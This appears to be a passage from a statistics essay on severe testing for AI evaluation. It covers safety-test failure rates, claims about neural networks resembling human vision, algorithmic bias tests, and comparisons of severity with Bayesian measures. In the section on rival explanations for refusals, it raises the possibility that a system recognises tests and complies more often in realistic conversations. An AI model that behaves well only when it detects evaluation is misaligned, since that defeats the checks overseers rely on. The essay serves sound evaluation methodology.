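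*IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of what language models omit from medical answers, has a table comparing the registered plan with what the researchers did. They had planned to give every response in the main phase a structured evaluation and to exclude pilot data. They evaluated only 245 of the 3,600 main-run responses this way, and 540 of the 785 scores came from a pilot. They also added a generic system prompt, though they had planned to use none. Readers can allow for these large departures only because the researchers listed them.

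## Moving from a measured failure rate to a broader claim about the system

Suppose a developer sends a system 3,000 harmful requests, the system refuses them all, and the test report is complete. The claim that the system complies with at most 0.1% of such requests passes with a severity of 0.95. The developer then announces that the system has learned to recognise harmful intent.

The claim about the rate is a statistical claim about how often something happens, while the announcement is a substantive claim about why it happens, with implications for requests unlike those in the test. Suppose the system really refuses any request that contains a word from a certain list, such as "bomb" or "poison", and all 3,000 requests contained one. The announcement would then be false, but the system would still have been certain to refuse every request in the test. When a claim can be false in several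 ways, Mayo requires that a test would probably have given a less favourable result under each of them. Under the word-list explanation that probability is zero, so the announcement passes with a severity of zero, and testing more requests of the same kind wouldn't raise it.

### Matching scores and human vision

Psychologists have had this argument about deep neural networks, the layered programs behind most modern AI. These networks can match or beat people at naming objects in photographs. They also predict which mistakes people make and how cells in the visual cortex respond. Many researchers have inferred from these results that the networks recognise objects in much the same way people do.

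*Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2022) argues that good predictions don't show a shared mechanism. A digital clock predicts the time on a mechanical clock perfectly, although the two work differently. The paper also describes experiments in which networks predicted well but worked differently from human vision. In one, researchers added pixels to photographs in positions that gave away the object's category. Networks learned to classify the images by these pixels instead of the objects, even when a person could hardly see the pixels.

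Another experiment compared such networks with recordings from the visual cortex of macaques. For every pair of images, the usual measure calculates how differently the network responds to the two and how differently the brain does, then correlates the two sets of differences. With the pixels in certain positions, a network that relied on them scored as high as networks trained on ordinary photographs. A high score is therefore poor evidence that a network recognises objects as a macaque does.

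*On the importance of severely testing deep learning models of cognition* (2023), by Bowers and colleagues, applies Mayo's account directly. It gives several examples of strong claims about human-like networks that had not been severely tested, and partly blames peer reviewers.

### Keeping the parts and swapping their relations

A more severe test needs a case where human-like vision and its rival predict different results. In a 1996 experiment, John Hummel and Brian Stankiewicz taught people to identify simple figures made of connected lines, then showed them two kinds of altered figure. In one kind, a single line had moved so that its relation to its neighbour changed, for instance from above to below. In the other, two lines had moved, which changed more of the image but kept all such relations. People often mistook the figures with two moved lines for the original, but rarely those with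 one. Networks that Malhotra and colleagues trained on the original figures classified both kinds as the original.

Accuracy on the original figures couldn't have revealed this difference, because a network that tracks only the parts would do as well on them as one that also tracks the relations. If the networks had represented relations as people do, they would rarely have accepted a figure with a changed relation.

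In *Human Shape Representations Are Not an Emergent Property of Learning*, Malhotra, Dujmović and colleagues (2023) made relations the only feature that identified a category, to test whether the networks had failed to learn relations only because their training did not require it. The networks still did not become more sensitive to relations in general.

Mayo discussed this case in January 2026 in *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)*. Reviewers often call results like these "negative", but Mayo suggests "falsifying" instead. A null result in a significance test usually means only that the test found no effect, whereas these experiments found a difference that contradicts the claim. Mayo adds that altering a network until its output matches people's would not restore the claim. That seems right if the alteration targets one test, for the same reason that rerunning patched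 prompts proves little. If the altered network also passed new tests of relations, that could support the claim.

### A memory for 256 digits

Bowers replied in the comments that he saw some progress in the field, such as a competition to build tests that make models fail, but "not much". One of his examples was Centaur, a language model that Marcel Binz and colleagues trained further on more than 10 million choices from 160 psychology experiments. It predicted people's choices better than existing cognitive models in 159 of the 160. According to *Not Even Wrong* (Pirolli, 2025), its developers initially called it the first true unified model of human cognition, but toned down the claim on publication.

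In *Centaur*, Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025) changed the tasks given to the model of that name instead of having it predict more choices from the same tasks. People can repeat back about 7 digits, but Centaur often recalled 256. In a reaction-time task, it could respond accurately in one millisecond or any other time the experimenters requested. A system with a human-like short-term memory would have almost no chance of recalling 256 digits, but the result is unsurprising for a language model that has learned to predict human choices while keeping its own much larger memory.

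Nature, which had published Centaur, declined to publish the criticism. In the decision Bowers quotes, the editor felt that Centaur's developers had acknowledged that it is not a theory and that nobody should expect it to match people in extreme situations. Bowers answers that it isn't extreme to expect a model of human memory to have a limited memory. The editor defends the statistical claim but gives up the substantive one. The digit test doesn't affect Centaur's record of 159 out of 160, but it refutes the claim that Centaur remembers digits as people do.

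Another way to test a substantive claim is to see whether a system without the supposed cause gets the same score. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) tested five other language models on one of the 160 experiments, a task in which people make two linked choices. They gave the models an example of how rewards work in the task. Without any training on Centaur's data, these models predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. A good score on this task is therefore little evidence that training on human choices produced human-like thinking. The comparison covers only one task and is rough, because they estimated the five models' probabilities from repeated samples, while Centaur's come directly from the model.

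### What newer networks can do

The 2022 paper concluded that deep networks account for almost no findings from psychology. Newer networks do better on some of the tests.

For *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), Doshi, Konkle and colleagues made pairs of images, using the same 16 square patches for both images in a pair. The patches might show a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. A network scores only if it names both correctly, and guessing among the nine categories would succeed about 1% of the time. The best of the 86 networks tested came close to human scores.

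Two of the networks had nearly the same accuracy (76.35% and 74.96%) on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. On the rearranged patches, they scored 23.61% and 77.78%. No one could have told from ImageNet accuracy alone that one network relied on the arrangement of parts far more than the other.

Doshi and colleagues also tested a rival explanation for the high scores, that a network might recognise the objects from small features where neighbouring patches meet. Three networks that can use only small local features named up to 61% of the ImageNet photographs correctly but scored at most 5.5% on the pairs, which is good evidence against this explanation.

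So it is no longer true that deep networks in general ignore how parts are arranged. But telling a wolf from an elephant is easier than noticing that a line in an unfamiliar figure has moved from above another to below it, so these scores don't overturn the earlier experiment. Three-dimensional shape was another weakness on the 2022 list. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* describes networks that judge it as well as people do on a benchmark where standard vision models fall well short.

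### Testing whether an algorithm predicts the wrong thing

Sometimes the most worrying rival explanation is known in advance. Amazon once had a recruiting algorithm that penalised applications from women's colleges. An algorithm that learns from past hiring decisions can predict those decisions accurately and still be useless, or even counterproductive, for finding good employees. Psychologists say that a measure has discriminant validity if it doesn't capture things it isn't meant to measure. In *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, Coston (2026) cites Mayo's work as a basis for a statistical test of this property.

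The tester chooses one or more permissible outcomes, such as grades, and an impermissible one, such as race. The null hypothesis is that the algorithm predicts the impermissible outcome at least as well as a permissible one. The test has three steps:

1. Use separate data to convert the algorithm's scores into probabilities for each outcome.
2. For each person, calculate how far off the prediction of each outcome was.
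3. Rank these errors, and test whether the error for the impermissible outcome tends to be the largest.

Rejecting the null hypothesis is evidence that the algorithm isn't mainly predicting the impermissible outcome, but failing to reject it is inconclusive because the sample may have been too small.

Coston applied the test to a model that predicts law students' first-year grades from their admission test scores and college grades. The permissible outcomes were first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam. Gender was the worst-predicted outcome for 45.7% of students and the best-predicted for 2.4%, so the model passed for gender. It did not pass for race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91%. A version trained to hide race did not pass either.

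The 91% is weaker evidence than it looks because about 93% of the students in the data are white. After the first step, a model with no information about individual students would give each one a 93% chance of being white and a 50% chance of above-median grades. For the 93% who are white, its error would be smaller for race than for grades. This imbalance alone may explain why the version trained to hide race failed.

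The evidence about the original model is better. A randomly chosen white student has an 89% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen non-white student. A randomly chosen student with above-median first-year grades has only a 63% chance of scoring higher than one with below-median grades, and the figure for gender is 50%, no better than chance. The model's scores therefore separate students by race more sharply than by the grades it was built to predict.

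Coston also tested COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use to predict reoffending. The permissible outcome was re-arrest within two years, and the impermissible ones were being under 25 and being Black. COMPAS did not pass for either. The p-value was about 1 for age and 0.0255 for race, just above the test's threshold of 0.025. Even a pass would have excluded only one rival explanation. For example, the test can't detect whether re-arrest is a poor measure of crime.

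### Rivals that nobody has thought of

Mayo complained that Popper's criterion let a theory count as well tested merely because nobody had yet proposed a good rival. Roberts, in *Coping With Severe Test Anxiety*, makes a similar complaint about Mayo. Newton's theory of gravity passed many tests in the solar system. General relativity predicts the same results, to within the instruments' precision. If general relativity is true, Newton's theory was very likely to pass those tests, so none of them was severe, even though nobody had thought of general relativity at the time.

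Roberts also describes how to construct such a rival to any general theory by adding an unknown field that is too weak to notice wherever anyone has run a test but strong elsewhere. The same method works against the claim that an AI system is safe in every situation, because the system might be dangerous only under a condition that no test has included.

Mayo replies that scientists test large theories piece by piece. They run severe tests of specific claims, for example that a theory's prediction of some quantity is off by no more than a certain amount, and so narrow the range of theories that could be true. The philosopher Larry Laudan called this "balkanization" and thought it changed the subject, since the original question was whether there is evidence for the whole theory.

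Roberts doubts that even the individual pieces of a broader claim can pass severe tests. In 1919, astronomers photographed stars near the sun during an eclipse to test Einstein's prediction of how far the sun's gravity bends light. They could use the photographs to severely test the claim that the stars' apparent positions had shifted by the predicted amount. To conclude that gravity caused the shift, they also had to assume that nothing else, such as gas around the sun, had bent the light, and no test had ruled out every other cause.

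Roberts's solution is to make severity relative to stated assumptions, which other people can then challenge. To stop testers from assuming whatever suits them, Roberts would be impressed only by assumptions that allow several independent measurements of the same quantity. Those measurements might disagree and expose a mistake. OpenAI found the unrealistic parts of its simulation in this way when it compared its forecasts with real use.

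Roberts's objection seems right about the unqualified claim that "this system is safe." It matters less for most decisions. A hospital, for example, needs to know whether a system will make particular kinds of mistakes with its own patients, and tests can address that.

### Finding a test for each rival

A tester can apply the piecemeal approach to the system that refused 3,000 harmful requests as follows:

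1. State the broader claim. Here it is that the system refuses because it recognises harmful intent.
2. List the rival explanations that would have produced the same clean result. It helps to ask someone who doubts the claim to add to the list.
3. For each rival, find a test on which it and the claim predict different results.
4. Calculate how probable the observed result would be if the rival were true.
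5. Limit the claim to what the tests support, and name the rivals that remain.

The third step might produce this table:

| Rival explanation | Test | Result if the claim is true | Result if the rival is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system refuses certain words | Harmful requests without those words | Refuses | Often complies |
| The system refuses whole topics | Harmless questions on those topics | Answers | Refuses |
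| Training included the test prompts | Newly written harmful requests | Refuses | Complies more often |
| The system recognises tests | The same requests in realistic conversations | Refuses | Complies more often |

These tests can be much smaller than the original one if the rival explanation predicts very different behaviour. Suppose a system that relied on a word list would comply with at least half of harmful requests that avoid the listed words. It would refuse all five of five unrelated requests of this kind at most about 3% of the time, so five refusals rule out that explanation with a severity of 0.97. Ruling out a rival that predicts compliance with only 1% of such requests would still take about 300 refusals.

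If the system passes the first three tests and nobody has run the fourth, the developer can report that word lists, forbidden topics and memorised prompts don't explain the refusals. The developer should add that the system may still behave differently when it doesn't recognise a test.

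## Choosing between severity, likelihood ratios and posterior probabilities

A claim can pass a severe test and still probably be false. Mayo's critics usually make this point with a medical example. Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a test for it is wrong 5% of the time for both ill and healthy people. A doctor tests someone at random, and the result is positive. A healthy person would have tested negative 95% of the time, so the claim that this person is ill seems to have passed a severe test. But of 100,000 people, 100 are ill and 95 of them test positive, while 4,995 of the 99,900 healthy people also test positive, so only about 1.9% of the people who test positive are ill.

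Someone who answers "95%" commits the base-rate fallacy by ignoring how rare the disease is. The philosopher Colin Howson argued in 1997 that error statistics involves the same fallacy, and called Mayo's reasoning "demonstrably unsound". Dethier (2025) assesses this argument and Mayo's replies in *Who's Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?*

Mayo first replies that error statisticians wouldn't recommend a hypothesis test here. The doctor drew the patient at random from a population with a known rate of disease, so the probability of illness is an ordinary frequency, and an error statistician can calculate the 1.9% like anyone else. Hypothesis tests are for claims that have no such frequency. Dethier considers this reply correct and finds the same distinction in Fisher, Neyman, Pearson and modern textbooks.

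Spanos (2010), in *Is Frequentist Testing Vulnerable to the Base-Rate Fallacy?*, adds that a proper statistical hypothesis concerns an unknown feature of the process that produces the data, such as the proportion of boys among babies born in New York. The failure rate of an AI system is a hypothesis of this kind. (In Spanos's example, 50.3% of 2,000 babies are boys, and "at most 51.73%" passes with a severity of 0.90. Spanos then describes the data as evidence that the proportion is at least 51.73%, but that claim has a severity of only 0.10. Even experts can mix up a claim and its denial.)

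### Isaac and the town of Fewready

Peter Achinstein, a philosopher at Johns Hopkins University, makes a version of the objection without accusing anyone of a fallacy. He thinks evidence should give us a good reason to believe a claim, and that passing a severe test doesn't do this if the claim remains improbable.

He and Mayo argued for years about a student named Isaac, whose case Mayo (2014) describes in *Comedy hour at the Bayesian (epistemology) retreat*. Isaac gets very high scores on a battery of tests. A student who is ready for college would almost certainly score that high, and one who isn't would do so only 5% of the time. But Isaac comes from Fewready Town, where only one student in 1,000 is ready for college. If the probability that Isaac is ready is 0.1% before the tests (the prior probability), it rises to only about 2% given his scores (the posterior probability).

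Mayo objects that 0.001 is the frequency of readiness among students in Fewready, and it doesn't follow that Isaac himself has a 0.001 probability of being ready. Achinstein accepts this for frequencies but says he is concerned with how strongly we should believe that Isaac is ready. He thinks the frequency in the town can determine this if someone picked Isaac at random.

Mayo points out that a low score would have made Isaac's readiness even less probable, so the critic will believe that he is unready whatever he scores. The claim that he is unready therefore passes with minimal severity. A student with the same scores from a town where most students are ready would be judged ready. Someone who declared every student in Fewready unready would rarely be wrong, but would have learned nothing about any of them.

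In Mayo's terms, the claim that Isaac is ready is well probed even if it isn't probable. Dethier draws on the theory of knowledge to argue that being well probed is valuable. Suppose you hold one of 10,000 lottery tickets. Your ticket has a 99.99% probability of having lost, but many philosophers deny that you know it lost, because you would believe the same thing if it had won. Error probabilities measure whether a method's verdict depends on the truth. Dethier concludes that Achinstein's side has assumed, without much argument, that posterior probabilities matter most, but doubts that the Isaac example will persuade a committed Bayesian, who can blame the result on a bad prior.

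A reader of Mayo's post raised a harder case, in which two patients have the same symptoms and get the same result on the same tuberculosis test, but the disease is common in one patient's population and rare in the other's. The reader asked whether the severities differ, and got no figure in reply. The natural answer is no. With a test that is wrong 5% of the time, a positive result has the same severity for both patients, but the probability of illness is about 68% where one person in ten has the disease and 1.9% where one in 1,000 does. A doctor would be wrong to treat the two patients identically. Mayo warns that people belong to many populations with different rates, which is a reason to choose the base rate carefully but seems a poor reason to ignore it.

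### The same clean result with different priors

Suppose an AI system completes 299 trials without a failure. The claim that its failure rate is at most 1% passes with a severity of 0.950. Suppose also that every system either never fails or fails just over 1% of the time (treated as 1% in the arithmetic). A system of the second kind would complete all 299 trials without a failure about 5% of the time.

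| Probability of the bad kind before the test | Probability after 299 clean trials |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% |
| 50% | 4.7% |
| 90% | 31% |
| 99% | 83% |

The last row is the AI version of the disease example. Out of 1,000 systems, 990 are bad and 10 are good. All 10 good systems and 49 of the bad ones pass, so 49 of the 59 systems that pass are bad. The severity is 0.950 in every row.

Unlike Isaac, the system can easily take more tests. If the probability that it is the bad kind starts at 99%, 458 trials without a failure bring that probability below 50%, and 751 bring it below 5%.

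The result also depends on which failure rates the prior allows. If every rate from 0 to 100% is equally probable before the test, the probability of a rate above 1% is 99%, as in the last row of the table. But after 299 clean trials it falls to 4.9%, compared with 83% in the table. Most of that 99% was on rates far above 1%, which 299 clean trials rule out easily, whereas in the table all of it was on the rate that is hardest to rule out. So the analyst has to specify both the prior probability of "p > 1%" and how that probability is spread over the rates above 1%.

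For AI systems, any particular spread is often hard to defend. A developer might use the failure rates of its earlier models, but a new model isn't a random draw from them, and its training may have changed the behaviour in question. *A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation*, an abstract for a conference talk, favours Bayesian methods but acknowledges that researchers know little about how language models carry out mental tasks, compared with what they know about people. Their priors about the models are therefore weak, and test performance leaves many explanations open. The abstract recommends looking inside the models for further evidence.

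### What a decision to deploy needs

Severity measures the probability that this test would have shown a failure if the rate were above 1%. A posterior probability is the probability that the rate is above 1%, given the test result and everything assumed beforehand. A likelihood ratio compares how well two particular failure rates predict the result, which determines how much the test should change the odds between them.

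A severity assessment, likelihood ratio or posterior probability isn't enough to decide whether to deploy a system, because the decision also depends on how much harm the possible mistakes would do. Mayo accepts that these harms matter to decisions, although she wouldn't call the result a Bayesian decision theory. Kaur gives the standard Bayesian rule, which says the developer should deploy if the posterior odds that the system is unsafe are at most 1/L, where L is the harm from deploying an unsafe system divided by the harm from delaying a safe one.

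In the example with two kinds of system, an even prior leads to odds of about 1 to 20 that the system is unsafe after 299 clean trials. The developer should deploy if an unsafe deployment is up to 20 times as bad as a needless delay. With the 99% prior, the odds are about 5 to 1 that the system is unsafe, so deployment makes sense only if a needless delay is at least five times as bad as an unsafe deployment.

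People who disagree about the prior can use the rule to calculate how low it must be to justify deployment. If an unsafe deployment is 100 times as bad as a delay, 299 clean trials justify deployment only if the prior probability of the bad kind was below about 17%. After 459 clean trials, a prior of 50% is low enough. If a report gives these break-even priors, readers can compare them with their own.

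A severity of 0.95 does not reflect whether the failure is a misplaced comma or instructions for a weapon. But the harm a failure does can determine which limit to test. Suppose one failure does as much harm as 1,000 successful uses do good. Deployment is then worthwhile only if the failure rate is below about 0.1%, so the developer should test "p ≤ 0.1%". After 299 clean trials, that claim has a severity of only 0.259.

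A Bayesian would compare 0.1% with the expected failure rate, which is the average of the possible rates weighted by their posterior probabilities. The expected rate is 0.05% with the even prior, which favours deployment. It is 0.83% with the 99% prior and 0.33% with the prior that treats all rates as equally probable, and both favour waiting. With 2,995 clean trials, enough for "p ≤ 0.1%" to pass with a severity of 0.95, all three priors favour deployment. Testing a limit that reflects the costs removes most of the disagreement, but it requires ten times as many trials.

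A developer that has to make a decision should state its prior and how bad each possible error would be, since it will rely on some view of both anyway. Readers of a published test report have many different priors, so the severities and the full data are more useful to them than a single posterior probability. A regulator that certifies many similar systems and later learns how often they fail should use that base rate, much as a doctor would use the known rate of a disease.

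### A clean result against one failure

Kaur uses likelihood ratios to test the common assumption that one observed failure must be stronger evidence than any number of successes. The comparison is between a failure rate p and a rate half as high, and the likelihood ratio is the probability of the result at one rate divided by its probability at the other. The table shows likelihood ratios for a test of 520 trials, the size of AdvBench, one of the suites in Kaur's audit. The last column gives the severity of the claim that the failure rate is no higher than p.

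| Rates compared | No failures favour | One failure favours | SEV(p ≤ higher rate), no failures / one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.5%, by 13.7 | 0.5%, by 6.8 | 0.995 / 0.966 |
| 0.5% and 0.25% | 0.25%, by 3.7 | 0.25%, by 1.8 | 0.926 / 0.733 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.05%, by 1.3 | 0.1%, by 1.5 | 0.406 / 0.096 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 0.005%, by 1.03 | 0.01%, by 1.9 | 0.051 / 0.001 |

In the first two rows, a test with one failure favours the safer hypothesis because a single failure fits the lower rate better. In 520 trials, a system with a 1% failure rate would fail about five times, and one with a 0.5% rate between two and three times. The severity result is consistent with this, since "p ≤ 1%" still passes with severity 0.966 after one failure.

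The arithmetic is easiest with natural logarithms. A failure is twice as probable at the higher rate, so each failure moves the logarithm of the ratio by ln 2, or 0.693, towards the higher rate. Each trial without a failure moves it by about p/2 towards the lower rate, and 520 of them move it by about 260p. A clean result therefore has a strength of 260p, and a result with one failure has a strength of 0.693 − 260p in the other direction. The two are equally strong when p is about 0.133%. Kaur calls this the crossing rate, and gives a general formula for comparing p with a rate r times as high:

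crossing rate ≈ ln(1/r) / (2n(1 − r))

Above the crossing rate, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure. At twice the crossing rate, about 0.267%, one failure in 520 trials favours neither hypothesis, because the successful trials exactly offset it. Above that, one failure favours the hypothesis with the lower failure rate. With 100,000 trials, the crossing rate falls to about 0.0007%, so a clean result from a larger test is worth citing for rarer failures.

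The failure always counts against the lower rate, though the other 519 trials can outweigh it. In every row, changing one success into a failure makes the ratio about twice as favourable to the higher rate.

Kaur also warns against mixing this comparison with the question of whether a system can produce a harmful output at all. If a procedure has a 1% chance of a false alarm, a reproduced harmful output favours "it can" over "it can't" by a factor of 100, while a clean result is almost no evidence either way. Comparing that 100 with the 1.3 in the table would make failures look far more informative than successes, but the two numbers apply to different questions.

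Likelihood ratios are easy to use in decisions, because multiplying the prior odds by the ratio gives the posterior odds. In Kaur's example, a regulator considers an unsafe deployment 100 times as bad as a delay and starts from even odds. To justify deployment, the likelihood ratio must then reach 100 in favour of the safer rate. That takes 915 clean trials when the failure rates compared are 1% and 0.5%, and 9,204 when they are 0.1% and 0.05%.

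A likelihood ratio can favour a bad hypothesis over a worse one. If a developer claims a failure rate of at most 0.1% and a test of 520 trials finds three failures, the data favour 0.1% over 5% by a factor of about 1.6 million. But the hypothesis that the rate exceeds 0.1% passes with a severity of 0.984, so the same data refute the developer's claim. A defender of likelihoods would answer that 5% was a silly comparison, and that the data favour the observed rate of 0.58% over 0.1% by a factor of 16. That is fair, but it requires choosing the rival rate after seeing the data, and the best-fitting rate will always beat the others. Likelihood ratios work best when someone has named, before the test, two rates that matter, while severity suits a claim about a limit with no particular rival rate.

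### Bayesian versions of severity

Some Bayesians, including Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), agree with Mayo that tests should be severe but want to measure severity differently. In *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, they criticise her measure for ignoring the normal state of affairs, as in their example of the hot water, and for not rewarding claims that make specific predictions.

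Their main tool is the Bayes factor, a likelihood ratio for hypotheses that allow a range of values. The probability of the data under each hypothesis is averaged over the values it allows, so a vague hypothesis spreads its probability over more possible results. In one example, researchers compare two treatments for trauma. Under a vague hypothesis, the first treatment works for less than half of patients and the second for more than half. Under a specific one, the success rates are 20–30% and 70–80%. If the treatments succeed with exactly 25% and 75% of 20 patients each, the Bayes factor is 16.5 for the specific hypothesis and 3.9 for the vague one, each compared with a model that allows any rates. The specific hypothesis does better even with only four patients per treatment, where its Bayes factor is 4.4. Its Bayes factor also falls much faster if the results differ from its predictions.

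Van Dongen and colleagues treat severity as a property of the chosen hypotheses and the experimental design. They call a test severe if it is likely to produce strong evidence one way or the other and unlikely to produce misleading evidence. In one of their examples, a study compares two groups of 36 people, and there is a real effect of moderate size. The study would give misleading evidence against the effect 9.6% of the time and be inconclusive 55.1% of the time, so it isn't a severe test. With 190 people in each group, the chance of misleading evidence is at most about 1%.

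Their approach and Mayo's lead to nearly the same conclusion for 299 clean trials. The data favour a rate of zero over a rate of 1% by a factor of 20. If the rate were 1%, the test would produce such misleading evidence 5% of the time, which is one minus the severity. The approaches differ more when the result is less extreme. The chance of misleading evidence is calculated from a threshold fixed before the test, so, like power, it doesn't depend on the actual result. After the test, the Bayes factor alone measures the evidence, and it doesn't depend on the stopping rule.

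Both approaches require specifying what results to expect if the claim is false. Mayo has complained that Bayesians need a probability for the data under a "catchall" hypothesis that includes every rival, even those nobody has thought of. In *Error and Inference*, a review of a book edited by Mayo and Spanos, the Bayesian statistician Robert (2011) replies that severity has the same problem, since its definition also refers to what would happen if the hypothesis were false.

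In *Notes on Mayo's Notion of Severity*, Uchii imagines picking one of five coins at random, with probabilities of heads of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The claim is that the coin picked is the fair one. The other four coins have an average probability of heads of 0.5, the same as the fair coin, so one toss can't test the claim. Uchii wrongly asserts that the same is true of any other evidence from these coins. Two tosses both come up heads with a probability of 0.25 for the fair coin and 0.41 on average for the others. Mayo avoids averages by requiring high severity against each alternative separately. Uchii accepts that this works but says it substantially revises her definition and requires knowing all the alternatives in advance.

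For a failure rate, the alternatives are known. The claim "p ≤ 1%" is false for every rate above 1%, and severity is calculated at the one hardest to detect, just above the limit. At that rate, the probability of 299 trials without a failure is about 1 in 20. A Bayesian who treats all rates from 1% to 100% as equally probable averages the probability over those rates and gets about 1 in 6,000, which is why that prior led to such a reassuring posterior probability earlier. Severity is more cautious here, and it doesn't require anyone to justify how the rates are weighted. Uchii's and Robert's objection is much harder to answer for a broader claim about why a system behaves well, because nobody can list all the rival explanations.

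### Support from possibility theory

Cella and Martin (2023), in *Possibility-theoretic statistical inference offers performance and probativeness assurances*, share Mayo's aim of finding claims that the data really support, but think her measure is too high after some results. They give each claim a possibility and a degree of support, which is one minus the possibility of the claim's denial. As with severities for failure counts, a claim and its denial can both have little support.

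For 299 clean trials, the calculation goes like this:

1. Take a rate that the claim "p ≤ 1%" excludes, starting at the limit of 1%.
2. Measure how well that rate fits the result, by dividing its likelihood by that of the best-fitting rate. For a clean result the best-fitting rate is zero, and the ratio is 0.0495.
3. Find all the results that a rate of 1% would fit as badly or worse. These are no failures, and nine or more.
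4. Add up their probabilities at a rate of 1%. The sum, 0.053, is the possibility of that rate.
5. Do the same for higher rates, and take the largest value as the possibility of the denial. Here it is still 0.053, so the support for "p ≤ 1%" is 0.947.

That is very close to the severity of 0.950. The difference is larger for results in the middle of the range. In the earlier example of Ms Rosy, where the sample mean was 12.3, "μ ≤ 12.5" had a severity of 0.84 but a support of only 0.68. Cella and Martin's measure includes surprising results in both directions, while severity includes only those less favourable to the claim.

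In return, they get a stronger guarantee. Whatever the true value is, the chance that any false claim gets support of 0.95 or more is at most 5%, even if the analyst chooses which claims to examine after seeing the data. Severity gives that guarantee only for one claim or for a series of limits in one direction. Reports on failure rates often give both an upper and a lower limit, and if each has a severity of 0.95, there is up to a 10% chance that one is wrong. A tester who wants to keep the overall chance at 5% can use a severity of 0.975 for each limit.

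Cella and Martin also describe a version of their method that starts from the same one-sided test as Mayo's. It agrees exactly with severity when the test rejects its hypothesis. When the test doesn't reject it, this version gives no support to any upper limit, while Mayo's measure does. That would make it useless for safety testing, because no clean result could support a limit on the failure rate. Cella and Martin call Mayo's solution "greedy" because it brings in new tests without correcting for them, but they admit that zero support isn't satisfactory and prefer the other version, described above.

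### Does severity improve with larger samples?

Glymour argues that severity has a defect that power doesn't. The power of a test to detect any fixed discrepancy rises towards 1 as the sample grows. Severity instead uses the observed result as its cut-off, and that result shifts as its sampling distribution narrows. If the true mean is 12.2, the severity of "μ > 12.2" is therefore equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, whether there are 100 measurements or a million. Glymour concludes that severity doesn't converge, and that testers can fix this only by raising the threshold for a severe test towards 1 as the sample grows.

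The calculation is correct, but it evaluates the claim exactly at the true value. For other claims about an average, the severity is:

SEV(μ > μ1) = Φ(Z + (μ − μ1)/SE)

Here μ is the true mean, SE is the standard error, Z is the number of standard errors by which the sample mean exceeds the true mean, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. When μ1 equals the true mean, the second term is zero and the severity depends only on chance, which is Glymour's result. For any other μ1, the second term grows in magnitude as the standard error shrinks, so the severity approaches 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false.

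The next table shows how often three claims would pass with a severity of at least 0.95 if the true mean were 12.2 and the standard deviation 2, as in the earlier examples.

| Measurements | μ > 12 (true) | μ > 12.2 (just false) | μ > 12.4 (false) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26% | 5% | 0.4% |
| 400 | 64% | 5% | 0.01% |
| 2,500 | >99.9% | 5% | practically 0 |

Failure counts behave in much the same way, except that they can only be whole numbers. If a system's true failure rate is 0.5%, the claim that it is at most 1% passes with a severity of at least 0.95 in about 22% of tests with 299 trials and about 92% of tests with 3,000.

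The comparison with power is therefore uneven, because Glymour evaluates power at a distance from the hypothesis under test and severity at the edge of the claim. When the true value is exactly at the limit of its hypothesis, an ordinary test at the 5% level also wrongly rejects that hypothesis 5% of the time, however large the sample. The middle column of the table also shows what a severity of 0.95 means, since a claim that is only just false should pass at that level no more than 5% of the time.

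Part of the criticism still holds. A tester who always reports the strongest limit that passes with a severity of 0.95 will be wrong about 5% of the time, and collecting more data will make the errors smaller but no less frequent. In the example above, the reported lower limit would exceed the true mean by more than 0.14 about 1% of the time with 100 measurements, and by more than 0.014 equally often with 10,000.

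Whether small errors matter depends on the decision. If a regulator withdraws every system whose claimed limit a test refutes, it will mistakenly withdraw one in 20 of the systems exactly at their limits, even after very large tests. Glymour's remedy makes sense there, and large samples make it practical. With 100,000 trials and a claimed limit of 0.1%, refuting the claim takes about 118 failures at a severity of 0.95 and about 133 at 0.999. The stricter rule reduces the mistaken withdrawals to about one in 1,000 and still catches nearly every system that fails at twice the claimed rate.
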